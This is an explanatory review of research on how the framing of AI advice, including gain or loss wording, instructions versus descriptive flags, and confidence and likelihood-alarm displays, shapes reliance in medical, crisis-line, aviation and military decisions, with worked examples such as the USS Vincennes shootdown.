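# How the framing of AI recommendations shapes high-stakes human choices

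## Framing, reliance and how their effects are measured

A decision support system is software that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use such systems to pick out patients who may be getting worse, armed forces use them to identify targets, and intelligence agencies use them to sort reports. The model behind the system often produces little more than a probability. Someone then has to choose how to present that probability to the decision-maker, who may be a clinician, officer or analyst.

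The framing of an AI recommendation is how the system presents it, including the wording, order, timing, default, confidence display and explanation. For example, a hospital model might put a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 20%. Without any change to the model's calculation, the screen could show "20% risk of sepsis" or "80% chance of no sepsis". It could show a red banner reading "Sepsis warning" with no number, or the instruction "Start antibiotics". It could list the patient third out of forty, or tick the antibiotic order in advance so that the drug is ordered unless the doctor unticks it. Any of these could appear before or after the doctor has examined the patient.

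Some of these versions differ only in wording, while others also differ in the information they give. "20% risk of sepsis" and "80% chance of no sepsis" contain the same information, because each number implies the other. The red banner omits the number. "Start antibiotics" adds a judgement that treatment is worth its side effects at a risk of 20%. A doctor who responds differently to the first two is therefore responding to the wording, but one who responds differently to the instruction may have learned from the judgement it adds.

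### The same information in other words

Pure framing changes only the description. In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

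Their explanation is prospect theory, on which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 for certain feels worth more than a third of saving 600. In symbols, v(200) > ⅓ v(600), and the certain option wins. Losses flatten out as well. A certain 400 deaths feels worse than a two-thirds chance of 600, or v(−400) < ⅔ v(−600), and the gamble wins. (The theory also adjusts the probabilities themselves, which pushes the same way here.)

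It is debatable whether the two texts carry the same information. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, David Mandel argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If so, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, and it makes sense to switch choices. Researchers have since tested many variants of the problem, and the effect varies in size but persists. Mandel's point still matters for anyone writing an AI display, because readers may interpret two formally equivalent phrases differently.

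There is little evidence on the pure framing of an AI system's own advice. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, asked 750 people recruited online to act as recruiters and decide which graduates to interview. They saw each candidate's grades, work experience and test score, and an AI estimate. Some participants saw the estimate as a probability of success ("80%"), some as a probability of failure ("20%"), and some saw both. The wording had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI. Fewer than half of participants passed both attention checks, but the result was the same among those who did.

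Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the other facts about the candidate weakened the effect of the frame, since earlier experiments that found an effect often gave people little besides a percentage. If so, framing may matter less for doctors and analysts, who seldom see a number on its own. But the measure may also have hidden an effect. It counted people as agreeing if they invited a candidate at 50% or above, or turned down a candidate below 50%. If the success wording made people readier to invite everyone, agreement would rise for strong candidates and fall for weak ones, and the average might barely change.

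Most experiments on the display of AI advice change the information people receive as well as the wording. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) had almost 1,500 people estimate prices, and found that they relied more on an algorithm "framed" as also incorporating human expertise. That description gives people new information about the algorithm. If it is true, relying more on the algorithm may be sensible, whereas there is no good reason to choose a different disease programme because "die" has replaced "saved". A designer can learn from an experiment that changes both wording and information that a display affects behaviour, but not whether it misled people or informed them better.

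The wording of a question can also change an AI's advice before a person sees it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven language models 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, stating the same probability either as the chance of a good outcome (gain wording) or as the chance of not getting it (loss wording). The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) changed in 32.4% of cases, but it reversed between yes and no in only 0.6%. Most often, a model that was uncertain under the gain wording said no under the loss wording. The share of recommendations that changed ranged from 22% to 63% depending on the model, and all seven models are older than the best ones at the end of 2026. In a smaller test with three of the models, putting the probability into a standard form before the model made its recommendation reduced the changes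 from 34.2% to 6.7%. A doctor who asks about the chance of failure may therefore get different advice from a colleague who asks about the chance of success, even if the designer has worded the output screen carefully.

### A gain or loss frame with an AI helper

Framing can also apply to the task around the AI. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) recruited 397 people online to search for the best setting of two on-screen dials. Each dial had 24 positions, giving 576 combinations, and people could learn a combination's value only by trying it. They could stop at any time and submit the best combination they had found. They did two rounds alone, then two more in which an AI helper took over the right-hand dial.

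Half of the participants saw positive scores and tried to collect points. The other half did the same search but saw negative scores and tried to lose as few points as possible. When the helper arrived, people in the gain group tried about 6 fewer settings over two rounds than they had alone, and their scores held steady. People in the loss group tried about 20 fewer, and their scores fell significantly. Gurney and colleagues conclude that some participants, especially in the loss frame, trusted the helper too much.

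The experiment also varied whether participants knew the best available score. The half who were told it tried about 6 fewer settings, compared with 19 fewer for the others. Knowing what a good result looked like seems to have kept them searching.

The loss result should be read with caution. People in the loss frame had tried more settings when working alone, so they had more effort to cut. The solo rounds always came first, so tiredness may have contributed, although the only significant drop between successive rounds came when the AI helper was introduced. The experiment also framed the points as gains or losses, but not the AI's advice, so it cannot show how a doctor would respond to "80% chance of no sepsis". It does show that a loss frame on the task can be associated with people leaving more of the work to an AI than is warranted.

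### First judgement, advice, final judgement

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision follows the advice. Counting how often the two match overstates reliance, because people often reach the same answer, right or wrong, without help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) therefore includes a group who never saw the AI's recommendations, and counts how often their answers matched its mistakes. Without this baseline, an experimenter would count errors that people would have made anyway as reliance on the AI.

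The usual remedy is a design called the judge-advisor system, in which the participant judges a case alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final judgement. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, used it for a task in which online workers had to spot fake hotel reviews. If a worker first answers "genuine", the AI answers "fake" and the worker switches, the advice is the likely cause. If the worker had already answered "fake", the final answer doesn't show whether they relied on the AI, so reliance can be measured only in cases where the worker's first answer differs from the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states this limit explicitly.

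When people see the advice from the start, researchers can compare them with a separate group who work without it. Suppose 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 10% of the advised group do. The advice has then reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method for datasets that lack a judgement made before the advice. If the advised group disagrees with the AI more than the unaided group does, the method scores the case as zero, so it doesn't capture active pushback.

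Asking for a first judgement has drawbacks. Many real systems show their output before anyone has formed a view, and people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Haduong and Smith's interface also prefilled the final form with the first answer, so participants who left it unchanged rejected any contrary advice. Participants changed only 11.6% of their answers when they had fixed pay and 16.3% when wrong answers cost them part of a bonus.

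Once the experimenter knows whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Possible algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias is following automated advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no warning. The table covers only the first error. In the sepsis example, the second occurs when the model fails to flag a patient with sepsis and the doctor therefore never checks them. An experiment that provides advice in every case cannot detect this error, so experimenters have to include cases in which the system should give a warning but doesn't.

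Algorithm aversion is rejecting sound advice because it comes from an algorithm. It is hard to establish that this was the reason for a rejection. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment with cadets at the US military academy at West Point, codes every rejection of correct advice as aversion but concedes that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. To isolate aversion, an experimenter has to give the same advice under a human's name and see whether people accept it more often.

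Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so describing it takes two numbers. Haduong and Smith measure how often people switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. A person who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

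### When accuracy rises and more errors get through

A single accuracy figure can hide this trade-off. The invented numbers below describe 100 yes-or-no cases in which the system is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. The same decision-makers see either a plain display or a forceful one. "Followed" means the final decision matches the advice. Some of those matches would have happened without the advice, but since the cases and people are the same in both columns, the difference between the columns comes from the display.

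| Invented figures | Plain display | Forceful display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 56 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 68 | 78 |

The forceful display makes people follow all advice more often, good and bad. Accuracy rises by ten points, but the number of system errors people miss also rises, from 8 to 14. They had caught most of the system's mistakes before, and now they catch fewer than a third.

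This happens because right advice is so much more common than wrong advice. If the system is right in a share *a* of cases, then

change in accuracy = *a* × (rise in following right advice) − (1 − *a*) × (rise in following wrong advice).

Here the forceful display changes accuracy by 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10 compared with the other display. If the system is right only half the time, the change is 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.30 = −0.05, so the forceful display lowers accuracy. Whether a display appears to help therefore depends on how often the system errs in the test, and experimenters often set that rate themselves. Haduong and Smith's model was 86% accurate on its full test set, but they picked reviews so that half of its predictions were wrong. This is a good way to study how people handle errors, but it predicts accuracy in ordinary use poorly.

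Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. In the invented figures, people using the forceful display reject correct advice 16 fewer times but accept 6 more system errors. If accepting an error does about three times the harm of a needless rejection, the plain display is better despite its lower accuracy. Striking a wrong target on the system's recommendation could easily do more than three times the harm of a needless rejection.

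In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working alone on a visual reasoning task were right 24.6% of the time. With AI support, they were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, depending on which of four kinds of support they had. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations written by a language model reached the right answer in only 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities. These low rates are surely due in part to the difficulty of the task, since people who solve only a quarter of the puzzles unaided would be unlikely to correct most of the AI's errors. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two displays, though the four kinds of support did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

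Accuracy can also stay the same while reliance gets worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that adding explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when its prediction was wrong, but overall accuracy did not change.

### Questionnaires, simulators and real operations

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than measuring their behaviour, but a single trust score cannot distinguish people who follow only good advice from people who follow all advice. Trust scores also predict behaviour poorly. In Kahn and colleagues' study, cadets and civilians of similar age and education scored almost the same on a trust questionnaire (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often.

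Answers to written cases also have limits as evidence. Much of the research on framing uses them because a researcher can change one phrase, hold everything else fixed and collect hundreds of answers, but a wrong answer harms no one. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes between breaking a rule of rationality in a contrived experiment and making a consequential mistake under natural conditions, and argues that the first does not establish the second. A questionnaire cannot show whether a physician who is swayed by the wording of the disease problem would do better with a real patient, a chart and a colleague to ask, or worse at four in the morning.

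Simulators add time pressure, competing tasks and visible consequences. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 30 people, nearly all students, in a simulated self-driving car on a foggy road. Participants played a word game until the car neared a junction, then had seven seconds to accept or reject its suggestion to brake or go straight on. Before each drive, the screen described the system's reliability as a chance of success or a chance of failure. Li and colleagues recorded what people did and how fast, and asked them about trust. People followed the suggestion in 52% of drives when the system was right half the time, in 76% when it was right three-quarters of the time, and in every drive when it was always right. The wording of the reliability message had no significant effect on compliance, response time or trust. However, with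 only ten people at each level of reliability, and one of those groups complying every time, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Field evidence comes from decisions with real stakes, but it usually lacks a comparison. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot at two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three aircrew died. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites these incidents as cases where automation bias played a part, because investigators found that the operators had complied with the system. Such an inquiry can establish what the screen showed and what the crew did, but it has no record of a first judgement made without the system, and no second crew who faced the same radar track with a different display. A hospital could make a comparison by randomly assigning wards to two versions of an alert, but it would still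 need a reliable way to find out afterwards which alerts had been right and whether any patients without an alert should have had one.

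## Recommending an action or describing a situation

Prescriptive advice names an action to take, while descriptive advice reports only a state or a risk. A designer can usually word the same model output either way, as in these pairs.

| Setting | Prescriptive wording | Descriptive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital ward | "Start antibiotics" | "High risk of sepsis" |
| Crisis line | "Call for police help" | "Flagged for risk of violence" |
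| Cockpit | "Raise the flaps" | "Ice on the tail" |
| Warship | "Engage this aircraft" | "Unidentified aircraft, closing" |

The descriptive version leaves the person to judge whether the risk justifies the action. US rules on medical software make a related distinction between a specific directive and a list of options. In practice, deciding whether to act can take very little thought. A nurse who reads "High risk of sepsis" may already know what the hospital expects next, so an experiment is needed to find out whether the wording changes what people do.

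### Police or medical help

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment, run online with 438 clinicians from US and Canadian hospitals and 516 non-experts. Participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers told them to contact the police only if the man might turn violent. Either mistake could do harm, because medics might meet a violent patient or armed police might confront someone who was ill but not violent.

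The experimenters randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. They also made an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model, and a biased version that was much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American or Muslim men. They created the bias with only 2,000 short example sentences.

A baseline group of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts worked without AI. Each of the other four groups saw one version of the model with one style of advice, and included 79 to 90 clinicians and 94 to 114 non-experts. In the prescriptive style, participants read that the model recommended calling for police or medical help. In the descriptive style, they read that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence, or they saw no flag. The two styles therefore differed in more than wording, because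 when the prescriptive style recommended medical help, the descriptive style showed nothing.

Adam and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 for race means that race made no difference to the decision. At an odds ratio of 1.54, participants who sent the police to 20% of white men would send them to about 28% of black men in the same situation.

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias. The clinicians' odds ratios were 0.84 for African-American men and 0.85 for Muslim men. With instructions from the biased model, these rose to 1.54 and 1.49, and the non-experts' ratios reached 1.55 and 1.72. All four differ significantly from 1. With flags from the same model, neither group showed a significant disparity. Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptive flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement.

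The baseline may slightly understate the participants' bias. The summaries stated race and religion outright, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, voice or photograph might have brought out biases that a label did not.

### Comparing the two wordings directly

Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. Among clinicians who saw biased flags, the racial odds ratio was 1.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.65. That interval includes 1.54, the estimate for clinicians who saw instructions.

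A proper test divides the odds ratio under instructions by the odds ratio under flags. If wording made no difference, the result would be 1. Adam and colleagues do not report these ratios, but their published 95% confidence intervals are enough to approximate them. The standard error of each log odds ratio is (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) / 3.92. Because different people saw the two styles, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. "Adherence" in the table is the effect of the model's call for police on the participant's decision to call them.

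| | Instruction | Flag | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians** | | | |
| Adherence, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.24 (1.75–5.99) |
| Racial disparity, biased model | 1.54 | 1.12 | 1.38 (0.80–2.36) |
| Religious disparity, biased model | 1.49 | 0.79 | 1.89 (1.08–3.30) |
| Adherence, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 | 1.75 (0.95–3.19) |
| **Non-experts** | | | |
| Adherence, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 | 3.86 (2.31–6.45) |
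| Racial disparity, biased model | 1.55 | 1.02 | 1.52 (0.96–2.40) |
| Religious disparity, biased model | 1.72 | 0.83 | 2.07 (1.28–3.35) |
| Adherence, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 | 2.43 (1.41–4.19) |

The wording clearly changed how far people followed the biased model. Its effect on religious disparity is also fairly clear, though only barely for clinicians. The evidence on racial disparity is weaker. Neither sample alone rules out equal racial disparity under the two wordings, and pooling them barely does, with a ratio of 1.46 (1.03–2.07). The clinicians' racial odds ratio was 1.33 times as high with biased flags as with no AI (0.80–2.22), so biased flags may also have done some harm.

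Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. If a clinician would otherwise have a 30% chance of calling the police, an odds ratio of 2.74 raises that chance to 54%, while one of 1.57 raises it to only 40%. The interval on this comparison just includes 1 for clinicians, but the weakening is clear for non-experts, who hardly responded to flags from either model.

Clinicians seemed more discerning, following the unbiased flags (1.57) and ignoring the biased ones (0.87), though the same direct test gives a borderline ratio of 1.80 (1.00–3.26). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians stopped finding the biased model reasonable because it recommended the police so often. The data best support the view that a flag influences decisions less than an instruction does, whichever model produces it. Flags therefore reduce both the harm from a bad model and the benefit from a good one.

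The experiment cannot show how the gain compares with the loss, because it recorded who called the police but not whether the man would have turned violent. Without that information, right and wrong advice cannot be counted separately. "Unbiased" meant only that the model treated the groups alike, and an unbiased model can still be inaccurate.

### Status and command displays

Aviation researchers had studied the same choice two decades earlier, using advice they knew to be right or wrong. A status display shows the condition of the aircraft, and a command display shows what the pilot should do about it. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display.

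Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information hurt performance more with command displays, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

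The study had only nine pilots per group, but they were trained operators doing something close to their real job. The result fits with the crisis-line experiment's finding that wrong advice does more harm as an instruction than as a description. However, the status display still helped pilots when it was right, whereas non-experts on the crisis line made almost no use of flags. This may be because the displays gave pilots a fact they could reason from. A pilot who knows about the ice can work out what to do, but someone who reads "flagged for risk of violence" learns nothing about this particular man that they could check against the call. If this explanation is right, a designer who switches from instructions to descriptions should provide more information than a warning label does.

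A status display can still mislead people, as it did the pilots whose displays were inaccurate. Even when the display is accurate, the person who needs the information may not receive it.

### Altitude on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their movements, but it could not identify their type, so the crew had to judge that themselves. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis correctly recorded the airliner as climbing the whole way. But the captain heard that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

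The captain got most of his visual information from large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on small readouts at the consoles, which the captain left to operators who were better trained to read them. He was also fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats and had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

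The large screens could also show labels that the crew typed in. One operator picked up a momentary military transponder signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left, and reported a possible F-14. Another then labeled the airliner's track "F-14", without the word "possible", so a guess appeared on the screen beside radar measurements.

In the last minute or so, a crew member called out over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was losing altitude. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the readout on his console, which would have shown the aircraft at about 12,000 feet and rising. The investigation attributed this to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the crew believed an F-14 was attacking, they unconsciously made the data fit. It found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have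 fired if he had used only its data. It recommended that the Navy reconsider the design of the screens so that they could show altitude. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed examining whether they could simply show "ascending" or "descending".

A later Navy account attributes the mistake to the system's numbering instead. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the captain asked about track 4474, the number Vincennes had first given the airliner. By then the computer had renumbered the airliner 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. The reply, "descending", correctly described the Navy jet.

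Cox, who directs the Navy's history office, states this as fact, but the official investigation concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred. The investigators reasoned that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, which leaves open whether the old number, 4474, had passed to another aircraft. The investigation's timeline suggests that it had. About two minutes before the missiles struck, an operator selected track 4474 and the system showed an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported their target's speed as 445 knots, when the airliner was flying at about 380.

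The match is suggestive but does not prove Cox's version. The published timeline does not record the captain's question, and the ship did not tape its internal voice circuits, as Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*. Roberts compares the rival explanations and concludes that the answer may never be known with certainty.

The kind of error depends on which explanation is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents the Aegis case as one where a bias against automation caused harm. That fits the official explanation, that people disregarded correct data. In Cox's explanation, the crew believed what the system showed them, and the problem was how it numbered aircraft. The word "ascending" beside the airliner's symbol would have helped in either case, because nobody would have had to read a separate number or ask for the track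 by name. It is less certain that it would have saved the airliner. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive.

### The value judgement behind a flag

A flag already contains a value judgement, because the model produces a probability and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it becomes a flag. This weakens the usual case for descriptive advice, which is that the system supplies the facts and the person supplies the values.

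The best cut-off for acting depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a caller will turn violent. Sending the police to a man who would not have been violent is a false alarm, with cost *F*. Failing to send them to one who does turn violent is a miss, with cost *M*. Both costs are measured against the right decision in the same situation. Then

expected cost of sending the police = (1 − *p*) × *F*

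expected cost of not sending them = *p* × *M*.

Sending the police is better when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when *p* is above

*p\** = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose the model estimates a 30% probability that the man will be violent, and two dispatchers accept that estimate but disagree about which error is worse. If the first thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for sending police is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%, and the police should go. If the second thinks a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, perhaps because the local police have a record of shooting people in distress, the cut-off is 2 / (2 + 1) = 67%, and medics should go alone.

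The formula also works backwards. An instruction to start antibiotics at a 20% risk of sepsis makes sense only if missing a case is at least four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

In Adam and colleagues' experiment, a flag appeared in exactly those cases where the prescriptive version would have recommended calling the police, so both wordings contained the same judgement about when a risk was high enough to matter. Someone who reads "you should call for police help" can at least see that it is a recommendation they could disagree with. "Flagged for risk of violence" looks like a plain fact, and it doesn't show whether the risk was 21% or 90%.

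Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, extends the objection to how the model is built. Developers choose what to predict, which data to collect and whether to impose a standard of fairness, and each choice can favour some goals over others. Zeiser argues that a decision belongs to a person to the extent that it reflects values they hold or have knowingly endorsed. A judge who relies on a risk score without knowing what went into it may therefore pass a sentence that partly reflects the developers' values rather than the judge's own.

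Zeiser still thinks that description leaves more to the decision-maker than recommendation does, and this seems right. If a system classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the doctor and patient can decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. An instruction to operate already specifies one of these options. The objection shows that descriptive advice is not neutral, but not that it is as loaded as a recommendation.

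A designer could partly answer the objection by printing the cut-off and the relative weight of the two errors next to the flag: "above 20%, the level at which a missed case counts as four times as bad as a false alarm". Or they could replace the flag with the probability, so that each decision-maker applies their own cut-off. But two dispatchers on the same shift could then treat identical callers differently, and an organisation may have good reasons to want one policy. The formula cannot determine who should set the weights, which is a question of principle.

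Showing the probability also works only if it is accurate. Suppose that only 10 in every 100 men whom the model scores at 30% turn violent. A dispatcher who sends the police when the risk is above 20% will send them to all 100, but would send them to none if the model showed the actual risk of 10%.

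## Showing how confident the system is

A figure such as "90% confident" beside a piece of advice can mean at least three things, and few displays explain which.

The confidence figure a system shows may be a raw model score. A model typically gives each possible answer a number and picks the answer with the highest one. The numbers often add up to one, so they look like probabilities, but they don't necessarily match how often the model is right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the language model GPT-4.1 placed pieces in a collaborative puzzle. Its raw scores for these placements averaged 97%, but only 53% of them were correct.

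The figure may instead be a calibrated probability for this case. To produce one, developers compare raw scores with the outcomes of past cases. If past advice with a raw score of 97% was right 60% of the time, the screen shows 60%.

A system can also show its average accuracy over past cases, but this figure is the same for every piece of advice, so it doesn't help people decide which answers to reject. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI did about as well on these cases as on past ones, they would have done much better by always accepting its answer.

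Users can also be unsure whether a confidence figure refers to the system's prediction or its recommendation. A hospital model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 20% may still recommend antibiotics, because missing a case is much worse than treating someone unnecessarily. Neither the 20% chance that the patient has sepsis nor the 80% chance that they don't is the chance that the recommendation is sound.

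### Ten cases at "90%"

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right at that level of confidence. For a perfectly calibrated system,

P(advice is right | stated confidence is *c*) = *c*, for every value of *c* that the system displays.

Suppose a system labels ten vehicles in drone images as tanks, each with 90% confidence. If it is calibrated, nine of the ten will be tanks on average. A calibrated system has to be wrong in a tenth of such cases, so the one mistake is not a sign of a fault. The system is overconfident if only six in ten are tanks over the long run, and underconfident if all ten are.

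Ten cases are too few to tell whether a system that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. A system that is right that often gets exactly nine right in only 39% of sets of ten, and seven or fewer in 7%. A system that is right only 70% of the time still gets nine or ten right in 15% of sets. The standard error of the share of correct answers in *n* cases is √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*) for a calibrated system, which is 3 percentage points for 100 cases and 1 point for 900. Few operators will see that many cases at one confidence level and learn how each turned out, so most depend on the developers' tests.

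Those tests apply only to conditions like the ones the developers tested. Suppose they checked 100 images labelled "90%", with these invented results:

| Weather | Images | Labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 78 |
| Fog | 20 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 90 |

The system is perfectly calibrated on this set. In winter, when half the images are foggy, about 79 in 100 labels marked "90%" will be right, and on a foggy day only 60 in 100 will be. The screen will show 90% in both cases. A change in how common tanks are can have the same effect, even in clear weather. In the opinion piece *Military AI*, Oktenli makes this point about a targeting recommendation marked 87%, which looks the same whether or not the case resembles those used in testing. Oktenli argues that a system should never show such a number without the conditions under which it holds.

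### Learning to correct the number

People can learn to correct a badly calibrated confidence figure if they find out quickly whether the advice was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 online participants watch brief animations of coloured dots. An AI said which colour was more common and how confident it was. The participant judged whether the AI was right, then immediately saw the answer. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

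Participants with an overconfident AI judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. Groups with an underconfident AI (88%) or one whose confidence matched its accuracy (86%) finished about as well. A fourth group, whose AI was more often wrong when its confidence was high, reached only 69%, and 44% of that group were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds.

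This is encouraging about overconfidence, but the conditions were more favorable than those in practice. Participants got 50 immediate corrections in about nine minutes, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether an alert was right, and an officer may never learn what a strike hit. Li and Steyvers also designed the confidence figures so that an ideal observer could tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time, which is much more often than real figures allow.

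### Calibration without discrimination

Discrimination is how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system can be calibrated without it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but because its confidence is always the same, it doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

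A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1's raw scores in the puzzle had an AUROC of 0.64. Rescaling them so that 97% becomes 60% could fix the calibration, but it would leave the cases in the same order, so the AUROC would not change.

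Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for language models answering factual questions and found that the AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. To cut the errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. The results they reviewed come from models such as GPT-4, which are well behind the best ones at the end of 2026, so current figures may be better.

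### Graded alarms

Engineers were working on confidence displays long before language models. An ordinary alarm is either silent or sounding, and designers often set it to sound at the slightest sign of trouble so that it misses nothing. Most alarms are then false, and operators start to ignore them. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alternative, the likelihood alarm, which used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely it was that something was wrong. They found that such alarms could improve people's performance on both the monitoring task and the task they were doing alongside it.

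Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarms with two, three and four stages in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014). In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students placed orders while an automatic monitor checked 100 containers, of which about 30 were faulty. When the monitor raised an alert, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, which they could not inspect themselves. They had practised with the alarm and knew how often each type of alert was right. All three systems raised 68 alerts.

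| Alarm system | Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three stages | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four stages | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

People with the ordinary alarm ignored almost half the alerts but had no way of knowing which ones to ignore. Those with graded alarms acted on every red alert and few of the yellow ones. People made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. However, the number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly, and Wiczorek and colleagues point out that misses are the more serious error for safety.

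They also suggested a simpler explanation for the four-stage alarm's success. Participants acted on most amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, so they may have been treating it as a two-stage alarm with a stricter cut-off. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this by adding a two-stage alarm with a stricter cut-off. With either this alarm or the four-stage one, people and system together told real problems from false ones better than with the ordinary alarm. The stricter two-stage alarm also led to the fewest misses overall, even though the alarm itself missed more real problems, presumably because people took it seriously when it sounded. So a designer may get much of the benefit of a graded alarm by choosing a better cut-off.

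### Pilots and uninhabited vehicles

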